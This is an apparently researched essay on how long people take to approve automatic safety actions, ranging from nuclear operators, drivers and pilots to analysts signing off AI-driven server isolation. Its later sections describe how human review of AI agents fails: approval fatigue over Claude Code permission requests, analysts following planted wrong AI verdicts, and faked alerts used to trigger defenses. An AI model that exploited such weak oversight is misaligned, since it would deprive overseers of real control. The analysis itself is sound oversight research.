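ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard for nuclear plants, took a different approach in its 1994 edition. It set minimum times according to how often an event is expected and how many controls the operator must work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, list the intervals, where n is the number of separate manipulations:

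| Expected frequency per reactor-year | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min |
| Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100 | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min |

An event in the middle group that needs three manipulations would therefore take 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 minutes.

The time allotted to operators can depend more on how an event is classified than on the event itself. Lee and colleagues describe a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. Korean analysts classed it as a frequent event but assumed that operators would do nothing for 30 minutes. It was classed as infrequent in the American design on which the Korean plants were based, and the NRC allowed credit for operator action after 10 minutes. The standard would give 7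 minutes under the Korean classification and 14 under the American one.

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean power-engineering company, consider 30 minutes too conservative because it makes the calculated consequences worse. Assuming a shorter time would improve the calculated results without changing the plant or its operators, so the shorter time needs good evidence.

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, tested an earlier draft of the standard, which used the same 5, 10 and 20 minutes for the period before the first action. They recorded 24 teams handling ten faults in a full control-room simulator. The table compares the draft's allowance with the time by which an estimated 95 percent of teams would have made their first relevant response in six of the faults:

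| Fault | Draft allowance | 95 percent had responded |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 5 min | 6.4 min |
| Leak in a condenser tube | 5 min | 5.4 min |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | 5 min | 5.0 min |
| Relief valve stuck open | 10 min | 5.8 min |
| Loss of outside power | 10 min | 0.9 min |
| Damaged fuel | 20 min | 0.4 min |

The teams responded fastest to the most severe fault, but Beare and colleagues found that response times depended on how clearly the instruments identified a problem and how quickly it needed a response, rather than on its severity. Teams facing the condenser leak had to check several instruments to find out which condenser was affected. For the loss of vacuum, timing began when the fault occurred, so the 6.4 minutes include time before anyone noticed it.

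Ordinary crews would probably be slower. The teams had four or five members instead of the usual two or three, they expected faults, and their response time was measured to the first action by any member. If four people each have an even chance of being faster than average, there is a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one of them is. A fast first action also did not guarantee success. When a water-flow controller failed, half the teams responded within about 12 seconds, but in eight runs the reactor shut down automatically because the team had not controlled the water level in time.

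Lee and colleagues trace the final intervals to simulator measurements from 1984. But in 1995 the NRC's independent advisers recommended against using the standard to decide when to automate operator actions, because its technical basis was not available for review. That concern was still unresolved five years later, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17, "Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions"* (2000). The standard's current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time requirements for their own manual actions.

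### When an operator may replace a machine

Safety rules set conditions other than time for giving a job to an operator. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) quotes the American standard as requiring that a single mistake in one manipulation must not push the plant beyond its design requirements. It also warns that operators cannot substitute for the automatic systems that protect a plant's safety limits.

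The notice describes a change at the Salem plant in New Jersey. After a small leak, operators had to switch the emergency pumps to another source of water, which took more than ten manual actions. The owner's new procedure assumed they had 11.3 minutes. The NRC objected that the owner had too little evidence for this in the hardest case, when a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews had rehearsed only an easier version. The analysis had also left out mistakes that would delay the operators.

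The NRC had earlier considered requiring plants to automate more of these actions. In the NRC's *Item B-17*, analysts assumed that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators would fail once in 100 under stress soon after an event began and once in 1,000 later. They estimated that automating some actions across 143 plants would cost $72 million. They called their uncertainties very large. The NRC eventually closed the issue without a new requirement because it judged that better training, procedures and plant-specific risk studies had addressed the concern.

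### Turning minutes into probabilities

Risk analysts need to know how likely operators are to fail in a given time, as well as whether they usually succeed. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in 1983, describes a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Its basic diagnosis curve gives the probability that a control-room crew has not correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event:

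| Time since the alarm | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 min | 100% |
| 10 min | 10% |
| 20 min | 1% |
| 30 min | 0.1% |

From 10 to 30 minutes, each extra ten minutes cuts the probability of failure to a tenth. The curve came mainly from expert judgment, which weakens the strong case it seems to make for waiting half an hour. Swain and Guttmann gave these values an uncertainty factor of ten in either direction, so the failure probability at 20 minutes could be from 0.1 to 10 percent.

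A method from 1984 called Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) adjusts the curve to the task. Its formula is:

P(t) = exp{−[((t/T½) − γ)/η]^β}

P(t) is the probability that the crew has not responded by time t, and T½ is the median response time. The constant γ is the fraction of the median that passes before anyone responds, η sets how widely response times spread after that, and β sets the shape of the curve. The constants depend on whether the crew is carrying out a practiced routine, following a rule or procedure, or reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

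If a crew following a procedure has a median response time of 5 minutes and must respond within 15, the time available is three times the median. The published constants for this kind of task are γ = 0.6, η = 0.601 and β = 0.9, so the bracketed term is (3 − 0.6)/0.601 ≈ 3.99. Raising this to the power 0.9 gives 3.48, and exp(−3.48) gives a chance of failure of about 3 percent. For a practiced routine, the constants are 0.7, 0.407 and 1.2, and the chance is about 0.03 percent. For an unfamiliar problem, they are 0.5, 0.791 and 0.8, and the chance is about 8 percent. The analyst's choice of category can therefore change the estimated chance of failure by a factor of about 240.

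### Why analysts distrust the curves

Simulator data from Beare and colleagues suggest that the HCR curves are too narrow. Even the widest curve puts the 95th percentile at 3.6 times the median. The ratio was larger in six of their ten faults, and about eight for a loss of cooling during shutdown. The comparison is imperfect because they timed a team's first relevant action, which may come before a full diagnosis.

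In the late 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, tested the method with crews in plant simulators. The three categories of task did not separate the response times as the method predicted, and analysts moved to a lognormal curve. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives the newer formula:

P = 1 − Φ[ln(T/T½)/σ]

T is the time available minus the time needed to work the controls, Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability, and σ measures how much response times vary between crews. If T is again three times the median, the failure probability is 0.7 percent with the smallest spread among the ten faults that Beare and colleagues studied (σ ≈ 0.45) and 19 percent with the largest (σ ≈ 1.3), so an analyst who knows only the median cannot tell whether the time is adequate.

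Small samples also make low failure rates hard to measure. If all 24 crews in an experiment succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a rate of 0.1 percent, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The lower ends of these curves therefore depend on extrapolation.

More time also helps less when the evidence is misleading. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway, had to identify and isolate a leaking steam generator. Only one crew missed the 20-minute limit in a straightforward version, but about half missed a 25-minute limit when another fault hid some of the usual signs. These times include carrying out the isolation, so they don't directly test THERP's diagnosis curve, but they show that a time limit is hard to judge without a description of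 the problem.

Analysts can also reach different answers from the same case. The NRC developed a later method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce this variation. It uses a more structured analysis of each task and models the uncertainty in the times.

### Ten seconds before the car stops itself

Driving rules give people much less time to respond, but the car can slow down if they do not. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver watching the road. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

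When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk maneuver, in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after issuing the demand before starting the maneuver, but it may start at once after a severe failure. The driver can take over during the maneuver.

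At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 meters in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the maneuver, adds about 163 meters, so waiting and then stopping takes roughly 520 meters. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody takes over. It cannot do this for an obstacle that appears 100 meters ahead, so the regulation also requires automatic emergency braking or evasive action when a collision is imminent.

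Ten seconds is longer than most drivers take to respond in urgent simulator tests, but some drivers have taken more than 25 seconds when there was no hazard ahead. The regulation does not depend on everyone responding in time, because the car starts slowing down if they don't. Late responses can still be dangerous, because a car stopped in a motorway lane can cause a crash.

### Five seconds to avoid another aircraft

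Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which first warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend, or not to. This second alert, called a resolution advisory, typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. TCAS is designed for pilots to start responding within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if it later strengthens or reverses the instruction.

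The usual response is a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the alert comes 25 seconds before closest approach and the pilots respond after 5 seconds, they gain about 460 feet of separation, allowing for the time the aircraft needs to reach that rate. If they respond after 10 seconds, they gain about 335 feet.

Pilots often do not respond as TCAS assumes. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm used radar recordings from the Boston area to report how pilots responded to instructions to climb. Only 13 percent responded as quickly and as strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 percent moved the wrong way. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to climb, so these figures do not measure reaction time alone.

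Pilots may also receive conflicting instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS over the controller unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Airbus has since offered an autopilot mode, first certified on the A380 in 2009, that flies the avoidance maneuver. This removes the 5-second delay when the autopilot is on, and pilots can still disconnect it and fly by hand. The autopilot can act for them because TCAS has already reduced the choice to a few vertical maneuvers and coordinates them with the other aircraft.

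### Acting at the last moment in a fighter

A fighter pilot may fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that took control early would interfere constantly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. It takes control only when a second or two remains before recovery would become impossible, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

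A warning at that moment would rarely help. Airline pilots in the surprise-stall experiment took about 4 seconds to make their first significant control input, and a fighter pilot may be unconscious. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the normal force of gravity. While his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

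By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving at least seven F-16s and their pilots. Investigators can be fairly confident about these cases because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft would have hit the ground.

Nuisance activations, in which the system takes control although the pilot would have recovered, are harder to judge. The designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, because pilots who found the system annoying might switch it off. Acting late keeps nuisance activations rare but leaves less margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. Without a published rate of nuisance activations per flight hour, readers cannot tell from the number of saves how well the designers balanced the two.

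### What makes it safe to act without a person

If nobody acts, each of these systems responds on its own. The reactor's cooling systems start, the car stops, the autopilot climbs, or the fighter pulls up. The machine chooses from a few actions that engineers designed and tested in advance. It does not have to diagnose everything that has gone wrong, and a person who responds late can still take over afterward.

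The limits on human override depend on whether the person or the automation is more likely to be wrong. Drivers and pilots can generally override at any time, because they may see something the sensors have missed. Nuclear operators can add to an automatic safety action but should not be able to cancel it while the plant still needs it, because their first diagnosis may be wrong.

A machine can safely act first only if its default action is usually safer than doing nothing, even when it has misjudged the situation. An unnecessary climb poses little danger to an airliner if the airspace above is clear, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX software endangered the aircraft when it pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Even a reactor shutdown is not enough by itself, because the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterward. Automatic containment in computer networks has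 to meet the same condition. Disconnecting a hospital's servers, for example, could harm patients even if it stopped an attack. If both acting and waiting can cause serious harm, giving a person more time to decide helps only if they can learn something useful in that time.

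## Human sign-off on machine-speed cyber defense

Isolating a server means cutting its network connections so that an attacker who controls it cannot reach other computers. Security software can do this in seconds, but many organizations want a person to approve it, because isolating a server by mistake can take a website or a hospital's records offline. Sign-off helps only if the person has judged the evidence and gives approval before the attacker does serious harm.

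### From the alert to the isolated server

Suppose security software detects a server connecting to machines it has never contacted before. It raises an alert, which waits in a queue until an analyst leaves another investigation to open it. The analyst then finds out what the server does, which program made the connections and whether there is an innocent explanation. If it looks like an attack, the analyst may still need permission to act. *Ask Me Anything* (2017) explains that first-tier analysts, who see alerts first, typically have little or no authority to act and pass suspicious cases up. The next person must understand the case before approving any action. Someone then isolates the server and checks that the isolation worked.

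Few good measurements of these stages exist. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations centers, reports that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort and that industry figures mostly give elapsed time. A ticket that waits three hours and takes ten minutes of work would count as 190 minutes.

The queue can be the longest stage. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models a center that receives 1,919 alerts an hour and can handle 1,920. About 1,175 alerts are waiting at any moment, and an average of one hour per alert counts as acceptable in the model. The best figures for reorientation come from simple laboratory tasks, which people need a few seconds to resume. These figures are probably a poor guide to complex investigations.

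Investigation times are better documented. A user study in *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports operators' estimates of about 10 minutes per alert for first-tier analysts and up to two hours for the second tier, with no upper limit for the third.

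Most figures for approval time are guesses. AFCEA's *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize-winning essay, describes a 20-minute approval window for actions such as isolating a server, but cites no measurement. It later gives 20 minutes as the time an overloaded analyst takes to triage an alert, so it is unclear which stages the figure covers. Good measurements of execution time are also lacking.

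### Trials of analysts with AI help

Many security centers now use AI to gather evidence and suggest a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one such companion at a university, where six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets. The median time from loading a ticket to closing it was 11.5 minutes, and the middle half took 7.3 to 27.9 minutes. The longest took about five days, because the clock kept running when an analyst set a ticket aside.

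The three analysts who used the companion most thought it saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 percent. However, nobody had timed the same work without AI, so this estimate relies on the analysts' recollections. One of the three had a median time of 20.6 minutes with the companion, but had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket by hand.

Controlled experiments give a better comparison. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025), 148 security staff investigated two simulated cloud alerts. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either ordinary tools or an AI product from the company Dropzone, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). Those with AI were 45 percent faster on one alert and 61 percent faster on the other.

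Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that aided analysts were more often right than unaided ones about whether an alert needed further action, by 97 to 68 percent on the first alert and 85 to 63 percent on the second. Virtualization Review gives the unaided groups 86 and 81 percent, but the alliance's own summary also gives 68 and 63. The study tested one vendor's product on two alerts, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other work.

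*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which evidence to look at without recommending a verdict. Thirteen people who were not security analysts took 187 seconds per alert on their own and 142 seconds with the assistant. Their accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 percent with the assistant.

AI advice did not make analysts much faster in the largest trial. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product with 167 professional analysts, who each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts took about two minutes per email whether or not they saw the AI agent's verdicts. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but two seconds is too short to open and read an email's files, so the unit is almost certainly minutes.) Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to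 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of that gain came from letting the agent close the emails it classified as harmless.

Bono also planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 percent of those working without AI. When it called a harmless email malicious, 54 percent of those who saw the verdict agreed, and 48 percent of the unaided analysts made the same mistake. This second difference was not statistically significant, but each person judged only one such email, so the trial could have missed a sizable effect.

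Incorrect "malicious" verdicts matter most for sign-off because they would lead to mistaken isolations. Analysts stopped fewer than half of these verdicts.

### The chance of approving in time

Sign-off comes in time when the human response time, H, is shorter than the time until the attack does serious harm, A, with both measured from the alert. A designer therefore needs to know the probability of this, P(H < A).

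The table below estimates this probability for three situations. In the first, a prepared analyst is waiting for the alert, has evidence that AI has gathered, and may isolate the server without asking anyone. In the second, an ordinary shift, the alert waits a few minutes and a second person must approve the isolation. In the third, a backlog, the average wait is an hour.

| | Prepared analyst | Ordinary shift | Backlog |
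|---|---|---|---|
| Queue (median) | 0 min | 5 min | 36 min |
| Reorientation (median) | 0.5 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Investigation (median) | 2.5 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| Decision and approval (median) | 0 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Execution (median) | 0.5 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| **In time if harm comes after 30 seconds** | Under 1% | About 0% | About 0% |
| **In time if harm comes after 30 minutes** | 99% | 46% | 10% |
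| **In time if harm comes after 8 hours** | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

The assumed investigation times follow the studies above, but the approval and execution times are guesses. The time for each stage has a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, so about one in 20 alerts takes more than five times the median at that stage. The interquartile range of the ticket times that Banstola and colleagues recorded implies almost exactly this spread. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent and that someone handles every alert.

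On the ordinary shift, the median times for the five stages add up to 24 minutes, but more than half the responses miss a 30-minute deadline. Any one stage can have a very long delay, so the median total is about 31 minutes and the mean about 40. One response in 20 takes more than an hour and a half. A manager who added up the median stage times would wrongly conclude that the center could meet the deadline.

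Under these assumptions, halving the investigation time, for example with an AI tool, would raise the ordinary shift's success rate at 30 minutes from 46 to 63 percent. Letting the analyst act without a second approval would raise it by the same amount, and doing both would raise it to about 80 percent.

No staffing arrangement lets people respond in time when harm comes after 30 seconds, but nearly any arrangement does when they have eight hours, provided that someone opens the alert. A center that never opens 10 percent of its alerts cannot respond in time to more than 90 percent of attacks, however much time it has.

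### What the 29-minute breakout time measures

Advocates of automatic response often cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike for breakout time, the period between an attacker's initial access to a network and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time for eCrime attackers (criminals, as opposed to those working for governments) fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds.

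The average breakout time is measured from when the attacker gets in, which may be well before any alert, so defenders may have less time to respond than it suggests. If the alert comes ten minutes after the attacker gets in and breakout counts as serious harm, only 19 minutes remain, and the ordinary shift responds within that time about one time in five. But reaching a second computer is often only a step toward stealing or encrypting data, so defenders may have longer than that. The average also covers only intrusions in which the attacker reached a second computer.

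Many attacks may also be faster than average. If breakout times average 29 minutes but are as skewed as the stage times in the table, half are under 18 minutes. Even if every alert came at the moment of entry, the ordinary shift would then beat only about a third of all attacks, compared with about 45 percent if every breakout took exactly 29 minutes.

### When to act without waiting

Being too slow to approve does not by itself justify acting automatically, because the alert may be false. Acting at once is better than waiting when:

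p × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alert is true, L is the extra loss from delay if it is true, and C is the loss a wrong action causes until someone reverses it. Rearranging the formula shows that the system should act when p is greater than C/(C + L).

The first example, with invented costs, is a reversible action: isolating an employee's laptop. Doing so by mistake costs $200 in lost work over half an hour, and waiting for approval adds $20,000 to the expected loss from a real attack. Isolating the laptop at once therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 200/20,200, or about 1 percent. In the earlier base-rate example, only 2 percent of alerts were true, which is still enough to justify acting without waiting.

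But that detector gives 1,000 false alerts a day, and a help desk that had to reconnect 1,000 laptops would fall behind. The cost of reversing an action depends partly on how many others need reversing at the same time. If each laptop stayed offline for eight hours, C would rise to $3,200 and the threshold to about 14 percent, so automatic isolation would no longer be worthwhile.

An action can also have irreversible effects. Suppose a server controls a batch process in a factory, and isolating it ruins a batch worth $400,000 that reconnecting the server cannot save. If waiting adds $100,000 to the loss from a real attack, the system should act at once only if p, the probability that the attack is real, is above 80 percent. If the attack would do $2 million of damage before anyone could respond, the threshold falls to 17 percent. The need to act quickly can therefore justify a costly automatic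 action, but only with reasonably good evidence.

The rule assumes that the person eventually makes the right decision. If a reviewer stops only a fraction r of the wrong actions and mistakenly rejects a fraction m of the right ones, the condition becomes:

p × (L + mM) > (1 − p) × rC

M is the further loss when the reviewer rejects a justified action. In Bono's trial, analysts with AI stopped 46 percent of the wrong "malicious" verdicts and rejected 12 percent of the right ones. If L is $100,000 and M is $500,000, those rates lower the threshold for the factory server from 80 to about 53 percent. The exact figure means little because phishing emails are a poor guide to factory servers, but it is clearly worth waiting less time for a fallible reviewer than for a perfect one.

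Estimating p is also difficult. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI investigation agent recognized 97.1 percent of true incidents but also accepted 85 of 319 false ones, or 27 percent. At those rates, the agent would pass on about 19 true alerts and 266 false ones from the 1,020 daily alerts in the base-rate example. If machines were isolated based on its verdicts, only about 7 percent of the isolations would be correct. That is enough to justify isolating the laptop when the help desk is keeping up, but not the factory server.

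### Whether a quick approval is a judgment

Even with AI help, people in the trials by Bono and by Singh and colleagues needed about two minutes to judge a single email or alert. Someone who approves an unfamiliar action in five seconds has therefore almost certainly not checked the evidence. An approval in a few seconds can still be a real judgment if the person or a trusted colleague has already studied the case.

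The best large-scale data on such approvals come from Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI agent asks permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users approve without looking. Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presents. They may find plans easier to judge, or have more opinions about them.

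Anthropic tested more directly how carefully people review permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

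An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the check as a replacement for manual approval, and the comparison does not include how many safe commands it blocked. The testers were also working on someone else's test system, where they had little to lose. A security analyst responsible for a real server might be more careful, although the testers knew they were being evaluated.

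The university analysts were more careful. Banstola and colleagues found that these analysts removed the AI companion's recommended action from 34 of 108 tickets, including 10 of the 30 that it had classified as malicious. In two of those 10, someone had already taken the action. The analysts often had information that the companion could not look up. For example, the companion did not reach a confident verdict on 15 alerts for a type of network tunnel. The analysts closed these alerts as harmless because students often set up such tunnels.

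These analysts had good reasons to check. They had to sign the closing report, they handled far fewer decisions than a programmer who approves hundreds of commands, and the companion was not an official tool. They also needed evidence that was easy to check, and they hardly used the companion until it attached screenshots from the original sources, which spared them from repeating each search.

To test how carefully its staff review proposed actions, a center can occasionally propose a harmless but clearly wrong isolation and record how many people reject it. Approval times alone would not show this, because a slow approver may have been busy with something else.

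### The dispute over human approval

IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that several executives at a security conference in March 2026 said human approval could not last. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud considered it too slow against attacks run by AI agents. Emma Smith of Vodafone argued that it would not work for large-scale operations in the long term. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company already did without it in some cases where confidence was high.

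DeSouza is right about attacks that do serious harm within 30 seconds. For those that take 30 minutes, the estimates range from 10 to 99 percent depending on how the center is staffed, so his argument may be a better reason to shorten the approval chain than to abolish it. Smith's point about scale is also persuasive. If 1,020 daily alerts took 12 minutes each, a center would need at least nine analysts on duty at all times. But if people reviewed only the roughly 285 alerts that an agent like the one in *SIR-Bench* would escalate, three analysts would be enough to keep up on average.

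Other security leaders doubted that companies were ready. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society said he would not let an AI agent lead his defense yet, though he was preparing for the possibility. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx thought many organizations' security was too immature. The act-or-wait rule supports Yalon's view, because an organization that does not know what its servers do cannot estimate C.

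Opponents of full automation also worry that an attacker could trigger the defenses on purpose. *The Intent Architect*, which favors automatic isolation, concedes that deceptive traffic could fool a defensive AI. Suppose 10 alerts a month call for isolating the factory server and 5 are true, so p is 50 percent. An attacker who can fake 40 more alerts reduces p to 10 percent, below even the 17 percent threshold for a very fast attack. Each mistaken isolation ruins a batch. A human reviewer helps only if they can tell the fakes from real alerts, and the 40 extra alerts would lengthen their queue.

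Another argument for human sign-off is that many attacks have slow stages. CrowdStrike, for example, describes attackers linked to China who set up long-term access to collect intelligence. If serious harm is eight hours away, people nearly always have time to approve a response. But defenders often can't tell from the alert whether an attack is fast or slow. If a fifth of attacks did serious harm within 30 seconds, two-fifths in 30 minutes and two-fifths in eight hours, the ordinary shift would approve a response in time for about 58 percent of them.

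No calculation can settle whether accountability requires a person. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief argues that when people cannot verify an AI system's decisions, responsibility shifts toward those who built the system and decided what it may do. This seems right for automatic isolation, because a manager can spend days examining a rule's likely errors and consequences before approving it. An analyst who approves each action in seconds has little chance to check it but would still take the blame for a mistake.

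Accountability can also distort decisions. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen of the security company Permiso says that people who take down the chief executive's email worry about being fired. If an organization punishes wrong actions but not harmful delays, its staff will treat C as larger and L as smaller than they are.

### Designs for approval

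Organizations can choose among several arrangements between approving every action and approving none:

| Design | The person's job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preapproved actions | Approves a rule before any attack | The rule may not fit a new situation |
| Veto window | Stops a wrong action before it happens | The attack continues during the window |
| Tiers by reversibility | Approves only actions that are hard to undo | Someone must keep the tiers up to date |
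| Rate limits on suspicious activity | Decides while software slows the attack | Legitimate work slows down too |

Preapproval suits threats that an organization has seen before. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks told CRN that responses to known threats could become fully automatic, leaving people to examine new ones. People could still have a lot to examine, because more than half of the alerts in the *SherAgent* sample had never occurred before.

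Like sign-off, a veto window needs an attentive person. On the ordinary shift, fewer than 1 percent of reviews would finish within five minutes, so a five-minute window would stop almost no mistakes and give the attacker five extra minutes. The prepared analyst would finish within five minutes about 60 percent of the time. If nobody is likely to use the veto, the system might as well act at once and let a person review the result. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated security center where analysts worked this way, supervising an AI system and reversing its mistaken blocks.

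Badlani and Bansal (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, propose sorting actions into tiers by how hard they are to undo. Software would gather evidence by itself, while people would approve steps such as isolating a production server. *The Intent Architect* would instead preapprove isolating any machine from which an attacker seems to be spreading. Each approach could suit different servers, since C might be close to zero for a server with a working standby and enormous for the one in the factory.

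Badlani and Bansal also point out that the right tier can change. Canceling a password is easy to undo if software can issue a new one at once, but not if the employee has to wait two days for the help desk.

They recommend starting an AI agent in shadow mode, in which it makes recommendations but takes no action, and then giving it authority over one type of alert at a time. Analysts should make their own decisions before they see the agent's, because Bono's trial suggests that seeing its verdict can make them agree with its mistakes. The trial period also has to cover enough cases, because an agent that makes no mistakes in 300 cases could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent.

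Rate limits give people more time to respond rather than making them respond faster. Suppose ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, can encrypt 20,000 files in 30 seconds, enough to do serious harm. If a server can change only five files a second when its activity looks suspicious, the same damage takes 67 minutes, and the ordinary shift's chance of responding in time rises from almost zero to about 87 percent. A limit applied by mistake would slow a legitimate backup but not stop it. However, rate limits do little against an attacker who needs to steal only one small file.

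Designers can also limit how many times a defense acts before a person must approve. In Claude Code, the automated check returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A similar cap on automatic isolations would contain the damage from a faulty rule or a deliberate false trigger. But an attacker who knew the cap could use it up with false alerts, and the response to the real attack would then have to wait for a person.

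### Where drivers and pilots are a poor guide

Several findings from cars and cockpits probably apply to security centers, such as the long tail of slow responses and the effect of surprise. But a driver usually notices the danger, decides and acts alone. In a security center, the person who understands the alert may not have the authority to act on it, and each handoff adds a wait and then time for the next person to understand the situation. However, a second person may catch a mistake, as long as they check the evidence, not just their colleague's conclusion.

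A driver is also always in the car, whereas a security center may have few people on duty at night. *Ask Me Anything* describes analysts starting work with a briefing on open cases, because investigations can outlast a shift. An approver at home may have to wake up, find a laptop and log in before the first stage in the table can begin. If the attack has disrupted the network, that person may not be able to log in.

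Because analysts work remotely, they also see only what the monitoring software has recorded, whereas a driver can look up and see the road directly. An attacker who controls a server may be able to alter its records.

The most important difference is that attackers adapt. Unlike a pedestrian or a faulty sensor, an attacker can choose a moment when the operator is least ready, such as a holiday, or hide among false alerts. CrowdStrike reports that 82 percent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders used valid passwords and approved connections that look like normal work. A center that practices only with obvious attacks will therefore probably overestimate how fast it can respond. For a fairer test, it could hire people who know its approval procedure to attack its systems and try to exploit the delays in that procedure.
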